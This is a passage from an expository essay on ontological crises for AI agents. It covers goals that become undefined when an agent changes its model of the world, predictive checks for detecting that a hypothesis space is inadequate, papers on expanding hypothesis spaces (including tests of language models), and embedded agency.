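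The goal concerns only the percepts, so the agent can add, split or discard hidden states without affecting it. The corridor agent could replace four cells with five, or with quantum fields, and the same stream of rewards would still have the same value. Of the three approaches, only this one leaves the goal intact under all three changes. However, the agent can't have a goal about anything else. As *ontology identification* explains, we could give AIXI the goal of receiving webcam pictures of diamonds, but not the goal of making diamonds. The set of percepts also has to stay fixed, because readings from a new sensor would need values, just as new outcomes do in Savage's theory.

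Goals about percepts can also be undefined when the state space stays the same. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc describes an agent that assigns a utility to every infinite sequence of percepts and considers every computable hypothesis. He shows that if the utilities are unbounded, every policy's expected utility is undefined. His proof uses assumptions that he finds plausible, except perhaps for one.

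Expected utility can be undefined even when every outcome has a utility. Suppose an infinite list of hypotheses has probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and utilities −2, 4, −8, 16 and so on. Each probability multiplied by its utility is −1 or 1, so the running total alternates between −1 and 0 forever. An agent can avoid this by putting upper and lower limits on its utilities, but this changes what it wants.

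### When the true model was there all along

An agent may also have the true model in its hypothesis space from the start, but have goals that cover only some of its models. Recall the person who gave a probability of 0.9 to a model of politics with three positions and 0.1 to a model with four. The table of presents has no values for a leftist. Let *x* be the missing value for giving a leftist the magazine, and *y* the missing value for giving her the novel. The probability that Jan is a leftist is 0.02, so the expected utilities are

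magazine: 6.076 + 0.02*x*

novel: 6.86 + 0.02*y*.

Neither *x* nor *y* is a definite number, but this hardly matters yet, because the novel is the better choice unless *x* is more than 39 points higher than *y*, and the other values in the table only go up to 10. If ordinary evidence later raises the probability that Jan is a leftist to 0.9, the choice will depend almost entirely on *x* and *y*. The person's goals had this gap from the beginning, and conditioning only made it important to the choice.

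The diamond-maker shows the same problem on a larger scale. Suppose its hypothesis space contains every program within some large limit on length and running time, including one that models every atom in the world correctly. A programmer could write a utility function for programs that represent each carbon atom as the number 6, followed by a list of the atoms it is bound to. The function would count each 6 whose list contains four other 6s. It would work only for programs written this way, and the program that best predicts the agent's observations might not be one of them. *Ontology identification* gives the extreme example of a program that simulates a different universe, in which a civilisation tries to predict what our agent will see. To count diamonds, the utility function would have to locate that civilisation in the simulation and extract its beliefs about our world.

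We could try to avoid this by allowing only programs in which carbon atoms are basic objects. According to the entry, this would have the same practical effect as keeping the other programs and giving them all the same utility. Suppose an agent gives a probability of 0.99 to universes made of quarks, and gives each of these a utility of *c*, whatever happens in it. In the remaining universes, one action would be worth 5 and another 3. If the agent's actions don't affect what the universe is made of, their expected utilities are 0.99*c* + 0.05 and 0.99*c* + 0.03, so the agent chooses the first action whatever *c* is. An agent that gave the quark universes a probability of 0 would compare 5 with 3 and make the same choice. An observer therefore couldn't tell from this choice whether an agent doesn't believe in quarks or believes in them but has goals that don't distinguish between outcomes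 in quark universes.

Goals can also be undefined for some hypotheses in Solomonoff's wider class, which includes programs that may stop producing output. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) generalise AIXI to allow utilities for whole histories, so they have to decide what a history is worth if the hypothesis predicts only its beginning.

Suppose a program outputs 1 next with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3, and stops with probability 0.2. A history that continues with 1 is worth 10, and one that continues with 0 is worth 4.

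| How the agent treats the missing 0.2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| As the agent's death, with a utility of 0 | 6.2 |
| As complete ignorance, assuming the worse digit | 7.0 |
| By scaling up the other probabilities until they add up to 1 | 7.75 |

Many writers treat the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter think it is just as natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next. They use the Choquet integral, which in this example assigns the missing 0.2 the lower of the two values. They recover the usual AIXI value as a special case, but find that their most general version of the death interpretation can't be expressed as a Choquet integral. The program and the agent's confidence in it are the same in all three rows, so no evidence about the next digit could show which row is right, and the choice depends partly on what the agent wants.

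### Preferences and plans formed in advance

Steele and Stefánsson propose a rule for agents that expect their awareness to grow. If you predict that your awareness will grow and that nothing else will happen to you, you shouldn't also predict that you will reverse your preference between two actions. Suppose you are choosing between a day at the beach and a day at home, and you suspect that there is some kind of weather you haven't thought of. You prefer the beach, but expect that you would prefer to stay at home if you became aware of it. Then you should prefer to stay at home now.

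They argue that otherwise you would be willing to pay to prevent yourself from staying at home later, and so pay to act on less information. They accept that it can sometimes be reasonable to restrict your own later choices. A man with toddlers might have a vasectomy while he still remembers the sleepless nights, because he expects to forget how bad they were. But he is protecting a better-informed decision from a worse-informed one he might make later.

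The rule excludes experiences that transform a person's basic values, and Steele and Stefánsson think some awareness growth might do this. It also assumes that the agent will have a preference later. An agent that expects new concepts to leave it with no ranking of the two actions can't adjust its present ranking to match. The rule therefore helps when goals survive the change, but gives no guidance for an ontological crisis.

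A similar question arises for plans that an agent committed to before its awareness grew. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin consider "updateless" agents, which stick to the plan that looked best at the outset instead of choosing again as they learn. Their example is Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. Alice faces an opponent who can predict her plan perfectly. If she plans never to swerve, he will swerve, which is worth 0 to her. If she plans to swerve when he doesn't, he will keep going, which is worth −1. She therefore commits to never swerving. When he keeps going anyway, it occurs to her for the first time that he might be a driver who never swerves, in which case a crash would be worth −10 to her. A closed-minded agent keeps to the plan, while an open-minded one asks what probability she should have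 given to such a driver at the start, and swerves if it is more than 1 in 10. However, an ordinary opponent who foresees this can keep going to give her the idea and make her swerve. Macé and colleagues still prefer the open-minded agent, because by her new beliefs the old plan was never the best one. Alice's goals stay defined throughout, since she knew from the start how bad a crash would be. Macé and colleagues leave open whether an agent should be open-minded about its values too.

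## How can an agent tell that it needs a new space and not more data?

An agent that is unsure of its answer can usually improve it by collecting more data. More data didn't help the agent with the slippery four-cell corridor. That agent became surer of its failure rate with every run, but its predictions stayed just as bad.

An agent can't tell from its probabilities that it needs a new space, because they add up to 1 over the models it has, however badly all of those models predict. Conditioning only compares the models with each other. If one model predicts the data a thousand times better than the others, it ends up with almost all the probability, even if its predictions are terrible.

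The update does produce one number that could help, the probability that the models together gave to the data. A low number doesn't by itself show that the models are wrong, because a correct model can also give the data a low probability. The correct model of a fair coin, for example, gives any particular sequence of 100 tosses a probability of less than one in 10<sup>30</sup>. The agent needs to compare the number with what it would expect if one of its models were right.

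An agent that assumed its steps never fail would notice its mistake on the first run. If it allows for failed steps, it loses this signal, because every run then has some explanation.

### Predicted and actual surprise

The surprise of an event is the agent's logarithmic loss on it, measured in bits. The agent can compare the average surprise its model predicts with the average it observes. More generally, it can fit a model, simulate data from it, and see whether the real data look similar. Statisticians call this a posterior predictive check.

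Suppose the corridor agent checks its four-cell model after ten runs, using the best failure rate, 1/4, and the four kinds of run listed earlier. These calculations again extend de Blanc's example.

| What the agent compares | Predicted by the model | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Average attempts needed to reach the right end | 4 | 4 |
| Average surprise per run | 1.86 bits | 2.25 bits |
| All ten runs are of the same kind | 1 chance in 5,600 | Yes |

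The first check shows no problem, because the agent chose the failure rate that makes the average come out right. The second shows a gap that is small for a single run but about twice the usual random variation over ten runs, and about six times over a hundred. The third shows after ten runs that something is badly wrong, because steps that fail at random would make some runs longer than others. Whether the agent notices the problem depends on what it compares.

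A more systematic check is to compare the agent's models with a predictor that uses no theory of corridors and only counts past runs. It gives each kind of run a probability of (times seen + 1) / (runs so far + 4). After six identical runs, the probability it has given the whole series is about 135 times the probability given by the best four-cell hypothesis. By a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939, if one of the four-cell hypotheses were true, the chance of this ratio reaching 100 would be at most 1 in 100, however long the agent kept watching.

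The counting predictor is a kind of catch-all, but it has the advantage of giving the evidence a definite probability. If the agent had put it on its list from the start, ordinary conditioning would have moved most of the probability to it. The agent would then predict the readings well but still have no idea of a fifth cell. The predictor also finds only patterns that counting can reveal, so if two kinds of run alternated, it would keep giving each a probability of about one half.

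### Noise, an exception or a missing rule

A failed check doesn't show what the agent should do. Almost every model is slightly wrong and will fail some check given enough data. In *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) distinguish between surprise, evidence that the current models are inadequate, and the value of acting on that evidence. They note that the difference between reasoning within a framework, repairing it locally and replacing its basis is familiar from the work of Thomas Kuhn and Imre Lakatos on science and of the statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi.

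The test environment has sixteen positions in a row, each labelled 0 or 1. The learner sees one position at a time and predicts its label. The familiar models are threshold rules, in which the label is 0 up to some point and 1 from there on. Random noise flips 8 per cent of the labels the learner sees. There are four kinds of episode.

| Kind of episode | Share of episodes | What happens besides the random flips |
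|---|---|---|
| Noise | 40% | Nothing |
| Exception | 20% | One or two positions always have the opposite label |
| Drift | 15% | The threshold moves partway through |
| Rule | 25% | The 1s form an interval that stops before the last position |

Of the four kinds of episode, only the rule episodes need a richer family of models, namely the interval rules. Li and colleagues create the episodes in matched groups of four, one of each kind, with the same series of positions and the same random flips, so that the failures can be compared.

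A single wrong label is surprising in all four cases. The evidence for a missing rule grows when failures recur at the same position and at neighbouring ones. In one example, a threshold at position 4 fits everything except two labels at position 15. An exact calculation assigns probability 0.71 to an interval ending at 14 and 0.21 to an exception at 15. These two explanations predict different labels at position 16, which the learner has not yet seen.

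The learner can carry on as before, patch position 15 by learning its label separately, accept a penalty to use the interval rules, or wait. Li and colleagues measure both the penalty and the quality of predictions in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The best choice can differ even when the evidence is the same. With a penalty of 4 and thirty predictions to go, the learner should wait if the next position is 16, because that label will help it choose. If the next position is 2, on which the explanations agree, it should adopt the interval rules at once. With a penalty of 16 and position 16 next, it should just patch position 15.

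They give a simple formula for the value of using the richer family now rather than never:

*H* × [*p*Δ − (1 − *p*)δ] − *c*.

The expected value of switching to a richer family of hypotheses is *H*[*p*Δ − (1 − *p*)δ] − *c*, where *H* is the number of predictions left, *p* is the probability that the learner needs the richer family, Δ is the loss per prediction from lacking it when it is needed, δ is the loss per prediction from using it when it isn't, and *c* is the one-time penalty for switching. For example, if *p* is 0.7, Δ is 0.3, δ is 0.02 and *c* is 4, the value is about −2 with ten predictions left and about +2 with thirty. So no fixed level of evidence is the right trigger for switching in every situation.

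A single repeated anomaly near the end of the row is enough to make a missing rule more probable than an exception, but it justifies adding the rule only if the penalty for doing so is very low. The decision also depends on how many other positions the rule would cover. Suppose there are two anomalies, and the learner hasn't seen any positions between them. If the anomalies are next to each other, so that the region they mark out contains only two positions, adding the rule is worthwhile as long as its penalty exceeds that of a patch by at most 0.14 per remaining prediction. If the region contains five positions, the limit is 0.68.

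Li and colleagues compared several ways of deciding with a near-optimal reference policy that knows how the episodes are generated.

| Way of deciding | Loss per episode compared with the reference (nats) |
|---|---|
| Small neural networks trained on this task | 0.04 to 0.09 |
| Counting repeated anomalies, without using the interval rules | 0.24 |
| Acting when the evidence passes a threshold, tuned for each price and length of episode | 0.42 |
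| Acting when the evidence passes one fixed threshold | 1.19 |

The second row is closest to the situation of an agent that lacks the right models, because its decisions use only counts of failures. But the researchers worked out how to act on those counts by simulating 200,000 episodes, including episodes with interval rules. The reference policy also gives interval rules a probability of 0.25 from the start, so "expanding" means doing a more demanding calculation with hypotheses that somebody has already written down. The study shows when a known richer family is worth the extra computation, which is an easier problem than noticing that one has to invent it.

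The researchers also described the task in words to language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In response to the failures, the models' predictions had moved towards the interval rule at 53 to 65 per cent of the points where the reference pays for the richer family. Yet when asked what to do at those points, ten of the thirteen models never chose to pay. Their predictions had also shifted at positions well inside the interval, as they would if the threshold had moved. The language models seemed to explain the failures with the rules they already had, much as the corridor agent did with its failed steps.

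When the prompt stated how much the richer family would gain per prediction, every model became more likely to pay as the gain rose, but eleven of them ignored the price and the time left. Three models that could reason at length before answering gave all three factors about the right weight. When the prompt gave only the history, just one of these three finished reasoning within the limit, and it still couldn't estimate the gain. These models are small for 2026, though a model with 32 billion parameters also failed to distinguish the four kinds of episode when it had to decide.

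### Errors that form a pattern

*Counterfactual Basis Extension and Representational Geometry*, by Amornbunchornvej (2025), gives a more general account of which errors justify a new concept. It represents an agent's concepts as directions in a space and each experience as a vector, or list of numbers. The residual is the part of an experience that the agent can't express with its concepts. For example, if the agent has only the direction (1, 0, 0) and meets the experience (1, 2, 0), the residual is (0, 2, 0).

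The agent adds the squared lengths of its residuals to a fixed penalty λ for each concept, and accepts a new concept only if that lowers the total. In the example, the direction (0, 1, 0) would remove an error of 2² = 4, so if λ is 10, the agent rejects it. If the agent has the same experience three times, the error is 12, which is more than λ, so the agent accepts the direction.

Suppose λ is 5 and the agent has ten residuals of length 1. If all ten point in the same direction, one new concept removes an error of 10 and is worth adding. If they point in ten directions at right angles to each other, no single concept can remove an error of more than 1, so the agent adds none, even though the total error is the same. On this account, an agent should therefore treat isolated surprises as noise and respond to systematic ones.

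Amornbunchornvej proves that any new directions the agent accepts can be chosen to lie within the span of the residuals, the set of directions formed by combining them. A direction at right angles to all the residuals would explain none of them but still add the penalty λ. The best single direction is the one along which the sum of the squared residuals is largest.

The result depends on this way of scoring concepts. Someone who hears the word "leftist" from a friend acquires the concept without having made any bad prediction. The theorem implies only that the concept isn't worth adding until there is something for it to explain. The theorem also doesn't cover a replacement, in which old concepts disappear, because the agent can only add directions. And it assumes that each experience already has a component in the new direction before the agent has a concept for it. The corridor agent's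 readings contain nothing labelled "fifth cell", so the agent would need some other way to turn its bad predictions into a new model.

In this theory, imagined experiences also add to the error. If the agent has the experience (1, 2, 0) once and imagines it twice more, the error rises from 4 to 12 and the agent accepts the new concept. Amornbunchornvej presents this as one of two ways imagination can help; the other is by suggesting new directions. But unless the imagined experiences carry information from somewhere else, the agent has counted one observation three times and has no more evidence than before.

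### Asking for new models

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) describes a program that chooses experiments and tries to find a mathematical law that predicts their results. The program combines conditioning, a predictive check and a source of new hypotheses.

1. It runs an experiment and uses Bayes's rule to update the probabilities of a finite pool of candidate laws.
2. It checks how far the best law's predictions are from the data.
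3. If the typical error is above a threshold, it asks a language model to propose new laws, usually giving it information about where the present ones fail.
4. It scores all the laws, old and new, on all the data, and rescales the scores so that they add up to 1.
5. It drops the lowest-scoring laws if the pool is too large.

Only the first step is conditioning, and it is approximate. Bayes's rule doesn't cover the check or the request for new laws. The fourth step applies the same formula to a changed pool of laws, so it doesn't condition the old probabilities on anything. Suppose two laws have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and a new law with the same prior as each of them fits the data twenty times better than the first. The new probabilities are about 0.047, 0.005 and 0.947. The old laws keep their ratio of 9 to 1, as reverse Bayesianism requires, but their total falls from 1 to about 0.05.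 The last step has the same arithmetic as conditioning on "one of the laws I kept is true", although the program hasn't learned that.

In the chemistry tests, the score of a law with *C* adjustable constants is

*N* log(*S*/*N*) + *C* log *N*,

where *N* is the number of measurements and *S* is the sum of the squared errors, adjusted for the expected noise. Lower is better, and the law's weight is proportional to e to the power of minus half its score. Suppose the old law has two constants and a squared error of 1.5 over 15 measurements, and a new law has three constants. If the new law reduces the error to 1.4, the old law remains about 2.3 times as probable. If it reduces the error to 0.3, the new law is about 45,000 times as probable. The penalty for extra constants helps the program avoid inventing a law to fit noise.

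The threshold check measures each prediction's error as a proportion of the result and takes the median of these errors, so one strange measurement can't trigger a search for new laws. Murphy points out that using the median can also delay the search when a single failure is informative.

Murphy tested the program on simulated enzyme reactions, whose speed depends on seven inputs, such as temperature, acidity and the concentrations of various substances. The program started with three measurements and chose 22 more. Its pool began with nine standard laws and up to twelve proposed by the language model, and each later request asked for six more. In one example, the check triggered a request after 6 measurements. After 8, the program had cut its pool from 14 laws to 6, which it does only if one law has more than 90 per cent of the probability and a typical error of at most 5 per cent. After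 15, the check triggered another request, and the program's predictions for new conditions improved sharply when it adopted a new law. The high probability and good fit of one law after 8 measurements had therefore not shown that the pool was adequate.

Overall, the program needed fewer measurements than the methods Murphy compared it with, but it wasn't always better. In one reaction, the speed was proportional to a power of a concentration. After 15 measurements, the program chose a law in which the speed levels off, with an error of 0.115, more than twice the pass mark of 0.05. A rival system's error was 0.018.

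Murphy's pool has no catch-all, so its probabilities don't allow for laws that nobody has proposed. New laws may also get too much credit for old data, a risk that de Heide's forward-looking agent avoids. The language model may choose the allowed range of a law's constants after seeing the measurements, and Murphy warns that a narrow range around a good fit can inflate the law's score. One safeguard he suggests is to judge new ranges only on later data.

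In Murphy's program, a fixed calculation determines when to look for new laws. An agent that relies on a language model's judgement may see the problem and still not act on it. Yu, Feng and colleagues studied a language model's failed attempts to discover laws in two simulated environments in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (2026). In roughly a quarter of the failures they classified, the model had recognised evidence against its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis.

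The proposed remedy is for the program to keep two records. One contains its current hypotheses, with a degree of belief in each. The other contains unexplained observations and directions worth exploring, to which the program assigns no probabilities. When a new result conflicts with a hypothesis, the program lowers its belief in the hypothesis and also notes a gap to investigate. Keeping both records improved the main score in all three sets of tests, with the same number of experiments allowed. The second record partly serves as a catch-all hypothesis, but it doesn't need a prior or a likelihood.

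### When the agent's choices hide the error

All these methods need data that conflict with the agent's models, but the agent's own actions may prevent it from getting any. Murphy's program, for instance, tries to choose experiments for which its present laws make different predictions. If they all make the same wrong prediction about some condition, this method gives the program no reason to test that condition.

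In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study this problem for agents with beliefs about causes. They imagine a tribe that performs a ritual before dawn every day because it believes the sun won't rise otherwise.

| | If the sun needs the ritual | If the sun rises anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The tribe performs the ritual | Sunrise | Sunrise |
| The tribe skips the ritual | No sunrise | Sunrise |

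Only skipping the ritual would distinguish the two models. The tribe expects a payoff of 9 from performing it and 0 from skipping it, so it never skips. The sun rises every morning as predicted, so the tribe's model would pass any predictive check. Halpern and colleagues call this a steady state, in which an action is best given the agent's beliefs and its results never change those beliefs. Similarly, a corridor agent that always stays near the left end would never have a reason to doubt its four-cell model.

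In the other example, a colonial governor in India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects the number of snakes to fall, but people start breeding cobras for the bounty, some escape, and the number rises. The governor had given this result a probability of 0, so he has to abandon his model, and he withdraws the bounty. He was as wrong as the tribe at the start, but the action he thought best revealed his mistake.

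Halpern and colleagues describe what happens after such a shock by giving each agent fallback beliefs for cases in which the evidence rules out everything it thought possible. They say that the agent need not hold these beliefs consciously or know in advance how it will react. They also assume that the governor's fallback is the correct model. Their theory therefore describes how an agent moves from one model to another on the observer's list, but it doesn't explain where a new model comes from.

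When outcomes involve chance, an agent may never see anything its models rule out, yet its beliefs and choices may never settle. In a third example, an agent can choose right or left. In one of its models, right has a 75 per cent chance of a reward and left has a 50 per cent chance. The other model reverses these figures. In fact, both have a 50 per cent chance. If the agent keeps choosing right, the results favour the model in which left is better, so it switches to left. The results there favour the first model, so it switches back, and it goes on switching forever.

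A predictive check could help this agent. If it always chooses the option that looks better, it must expect that option to pay off at least 62.5 per cent of the time, but it will pay off only 50 per cent of the time. The tribe can't use such a check, so it would need a reason to try something that looks bad.

Halpern and colleagues consider an agent that suspects its models are incomplete but doesn't know what is missing. It gives each action a probability, ξ, of producing something its models can't explain, and gives such a discovery a value, *v*\*. The value of the action is

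ξ*v*\* + (1 − ξ) × (its value according to the agent's models).

Suppose the tribe values each day at nine tenths of the day before, so that performing the ritual forever is worth 90. If its model is right, skipping one ritual and then resuming is worth 81, because it gets nothing that day. If it gives skipping a 10 per cent chance of revealing something unforeseen, it should skip only if 0.1*v*\* + 0.9 × 81 is more than 90, so *v*\* must be more than 171. The tribe would have to guess both the probability and *v*\*, much as an agent with a catch-all must. Halpern and colleagues point out that, in their model, an action that looks poor but might reveal something new becomes attractive only when the agent has no alternative with a higher reward. The tribe is satisfied with its sunrises, so it has little reason to experiment.

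## Does an agent that is part of its world face such crises again and again?

De Blanc's example ends when the agent replaces its four-cell model of the corridor with a five-cell one. A real robot would keep learning, and it would itself be a physical object in the corridor, with limited memory and parts that wear out. There is an argument that such an agent will keep running into ontological crises for as long as it lasts.

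1. It never holds a true model of its world.
2. It keeps improving the model it has.
3. Some of the improvements replace its state space.
4. Some of the replacements leave its goals undefined.

An agent can lack a true model of its world and never improve the model it has, as a thermostat does with a house. An agent can also keep improving its model without replacing its set of possibilities. Weather forecasters, for example, often improve their models by dividing the atmosphere into smaller boxes, which refines the existing set.

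### An agent that cannot fit inside its own head

The best-known argument that an agent inside its world never holds a true model of it comes from *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), which compares two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold in his mind every game he might be playing, and he never has to think about himself, because he isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same kind of stuff, so other things in it can damage her or copy her.

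Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Emmy embedded and agents like Alexei dualistic. Hutter's AIXI is dualistic. It considers only computable worlds but is itself uncomputable, so none of those worlds could contain it.

Emmy can't model her world in every detail, because the model would have to include her. That part alone would be as big as she is, leaving no room for anything else. A Bayesian learner rules out complete possible worlds, but Emmy can't store even one. Her learning problem is therefore not realizable, meaning that the true process isn't among her hypotheses.

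Some Bayesian guarantees don't need realizability. The agent's total log loss still stays within a fixed amount of the loss of the best hypothesis on its list, as with the universal prior. Demski and Garrabrant point out that few other guarantees hold. The agent's probabilities may swing forever, as with the fair coin and two false hypotheses. Events it gives an 80 per cent probability may not happen 80 per cent of the time, and its estimates of averages, hidden quantities and causes may be badly wrong. The slippery four-cell agent's predictions and estimated failure rate both go wrong in this way.

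A limit on prediction errors also doesn't guarantee good actions. A predictor sees what happens regardless of its prediction, but an agent that always avoids the right end of the corridor never learns what is there. According to Demski and Garrabrant, all known results about how well AIXI acts assume that the truth is on its list, and nobody knows how well it acts otherwise.

They object to AIXI because it defines rationality by making the agent far bigger than the world it learns about. They don't object that it is too slow to run, since a theory can explain something without being a usable program. A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, the web version of the relevant chapter, thinks ideal theories in general have this problem, because they tend to recommend searching through all practical strategies and following the best, which no practical strategy can do. A strong chess player may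 play the same moves as someone who consults every chess player in the world and weights their advice by past results, but she isn't following that rule, even approximately.

Another reader replied that searching every possible game of chess is just as impossible, yet looking a few moves ahead and then judging who is winning is a decent way to play. The commenter answered that there are many ways to approximate an ideal, some good and some bad, and the ideal itself doesn't explain which are good. This seems right, so a theory for Emmy has to specify which hypotheses a small agent should keep.

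### Can a part describe the whole?

It isn't always true that a complete description of something has to be as big as the thing. Consider this instruction.

Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Consider the instruction 'Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotes: "Write the following phrase twice, the second time in quotes:"'. Anyone who obeys it writes out the whole instruction. The quoted half describes the unquoted half, and copying supplies the quoted half. Programmers use the same trick to write programs, called quines, that print their own code. So a robot could carry a complete description of a world that includes the robot, if the description is short enough. In the Game of Life, a starting pattern that takes a few thousand bits to describe might grow into billions of cells,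 and some of those cells might form a machine that stores those few thousand bits.

The robot still can't keep a separate record for every state its world could be in. If it has a ten-bit memory, that memory has 1,024 settings, so the five-cell corridor and the memory together have 5 × 1,024 = 5,120 states, five times as many as the memory can tell apart. This limit matters less than it seems, because the memory doesn't have to keep a record of itself, and the robot needs only three bits to remember which cell it is in.

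Demski and Garrabrant accept that an agent can be smaller than the world and still have the right model. It might know the true laws of physics and the exact starting conditions, but be able to work out only roughly what follows from them. Suppose the robot tries to predict where it will be tomorrow by simulating its whole world step by step. The simulated world contains a robot running the same simulation, which contains another such robot, and so on. Without a shortcut, the robot never gets ahead of the world it is simulating.

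A true model is of limited use to an agent that is part of its world, because the agent can condition on evidence only if it can work out how probable each hypothesis makes that evidence. Suppose a hypothesis says that a lamp will light up on the next run if the 10<sup>30</sup>th digit of pi is even and stay dark if it is odd. The hypothesis is definite, but an agent that can't calculate the digit in time doesn't know whether the lamp's lighting up counts for or against it.

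Demski and Garrabrant call this doubt about the consequences of one's own beliefs logical uncertainty. They explain why an agent can't handle it by guessing probabilities for the consequences it hasn't worked out and conditioning on each new proof. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that no computable assignment of probabilities agrees with all the consequences of a rich enough mathematical theory. The agent therefore starts without a correct hypothesis about mathematics, and its beliefs swing wildly as proofs come in. The theory of logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, sets a more modest standard. No set of bets can guarantee a loss for a perfect Bayesian, but this theory considers only bets that someone could find by a quick calculation.

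Another reader of *Embedded World-Models* suggested that the agent could use a rough model of itself, as people do when they predict a conversation by imagining what a reasonable person would say. Any real agent would probably do this, but it would have to improve the model whenever the simplifications misled it. An embedded agent may therefore have a true description of its world, but the models it acts on will be false in places.

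### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Demski and Garrabrant describe a second obstacle, unrelated to size. Suppose you are mapping a road that a crew is still building, and the crew will look at your map and build the road somewhere else. Any route you draw will be wrong. Putnam's argument against universal learners also uses a sequence built to contradict the learner's forecasts, but in his argument those forecasts didn't have to be part of the world.

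The same thing happens in a game where one player hides a coin in one hand and the other guesses which hand. If each player predicts the other by running a copy of the other's program, each copy must in turn run a copy of its opponent, and neither program ever finishes. If one player could predict the other's choice with certainty, the other could change it. So assuming that each player's hypotheses include the truth about the other may be inconsistent as well as unrealistic.

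In 2015, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a way around this with an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. An oracle answers questions that no ordinary program can answer, and a reflective oracle also answers questions about programs that consult it. You might ask it whether a program will output 1 with a probability greater than 1/2. It answers yes if the probability is greater and no if it is smaller. If it is exactly 1/2, the oracle may answer at random.

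Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would answer yes and the program would always output 0. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would answer no and the program would always output 1. Both cases are contradictory, so the program must output 1 exactly half the time, and the oracle must answer yes half the time. A forecast of 1/2 is therefore correct, even though the program is designed to contradict forecasts about itself.

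Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used these oracles in 2016 to define a large class of agents whose hypotheses include one another. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Meulemans and colleagues (2025), takes a related approach. It extends AIXI to agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations, so that they learn about themselves as part of the world. In theory, such agents can make consistent predictions about one another.

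The agents in these theories need unlimited computing power, so nobody could build one. But the results show that an agent's world model can include the agent itself without contradiction. A real robot's hypothesis space leaves out the truth because the robot's computing power is limited.

### Learning in a world that is too big

Javed and Sutton (2024) propose the big world hypothesis, the idea that an agent's limited size will always matter. They argue that in many decision problems the agent is many orders of magnitude smaller than its environment, so it can neither perceive the environment's full state nor store the best action for every state. Faster computers won't necessarily change this, because the agent will then have to deal with more powerful computers in its world too.

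On this view, an agent may have reason to keep learning even if nothing in the world changes. Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of 200 cells, and its steps fail 10 per cent of the time in the left half and 50 per cent in the right half. The robot can store only one failure rate. If it settles on the average, 30 per cent, it will be wrong by 20 percentage points everywhere. If it keeps adjusting the number to recent experience, it will be nearly right except just after each crossing of the middle, when it has to relearn the number.

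This robot never stops learning, but it only revises a number within a fixed state space. An agent that can't hold the true model therefore won't necessarily need new concepts again and again, since it could keep adjusting its existing ones forever.

An agent that is part of its world may also not need a complete model of it. Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, allows a hypothesis to be a set of probability distributions, all those consistent with a partial description of the world. The agent judges a plan by its worst expected result under any distribution in the set. The true distribution has to be in the set, but the agent doesn't have to be able to describe it.

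For example, suppose the corridor agent believes only that the corridor has four to six cells and that its steps never fail. It starts at the left end, gets 10 for finishing at the right end and loses 1 for each step it attempts.

| Plan | Four cells | Five cells | Six cells | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three steps right | 7 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Four steps right | 6 | 6 | −4 | −4 |
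| Five steps right | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The agent takes five steps and gets 5 whatever the length of the corridor. The corridor may also have lamps that flicker according to a rule the agent could never work out. The hypothesis is still true, because it doesn't cover the lamps.

With this method, the agent takes one more step than it needs to if the corridor has five cells. If the corridor has seven, the hypothesis is false, and the agent takes five steps and stops short of the end. The agent could avoid being wrong by allowing every possible world, but then every plan might have the same worst case, and it would have no reason to choose one over another. So an infra-Bayesian agent still needs hypotheses that are both true and useful, and it still has to think of a new one in some worlds, though in fewer.

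A partial hypothesis also doesn't determine what the agent should want. If the agent's goal is to stand in old cell 3, it can't calculate a worst case until it knows which cells count as old cell 3. Kosoy's later theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, is an attempt to solve this by defining goals in terms of which computations the universe runs, whatever the universe consists of.

### Would an agent outside the world be any safer?

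Demski and Garrabrant list ontological crises among the problems of embedded agents, but a dualistic agent could have one too. De Blanc's agent is an example, since its model doesn't represent the agent's memory or thinking.

Their paper suggests that an agent that is part of its world may face such crises repeatedly. An agent much smaller than its world can't track the particles, so it has to use high-level models of things like tables and chairs. It will also have more detailed models for some purposes, and the models won't match perfectly. When they conflict, the agent has to decide whether the high-level model is a harmless approximation or seriously wrong. Sometimes an object the agent values turns out to be missing from the better model. Alexei may have a crisis if he didn't start with the right game in mind, but Emmy can never start with all the detailed models she might need.

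The objection is still partly right, because this answer depends on the agent's size. A tiny agent looking at a huge world from outside would also need high-level models. Being large also doesn't protect an agent's goals, as we saw with the universal prior.

Being part of the world does matter for goals about the agent's own inputs. AIXI's goal concerns only its reward signal, so it still applies when AIXI's account of hidden states changes. For an embedded agent, though, that signal is another physical object. Suppose a robot wants the meter on its chest to show a high number, and then someone copies its program into a second robot with its own meter. The old goal doesn't settle whether the second meter matters. If an engineer replaces the meter with one that shows two numbers, the goal no longer ranks all the possible readings. Demski and Garrabrant point out more generally that embedded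 agents have no well-defined input and output channels, and that a large enough world may contain copies of the agent, so a goal about inputs can become as unclear as a goal about cells.

### How often does a better model replace the old one?

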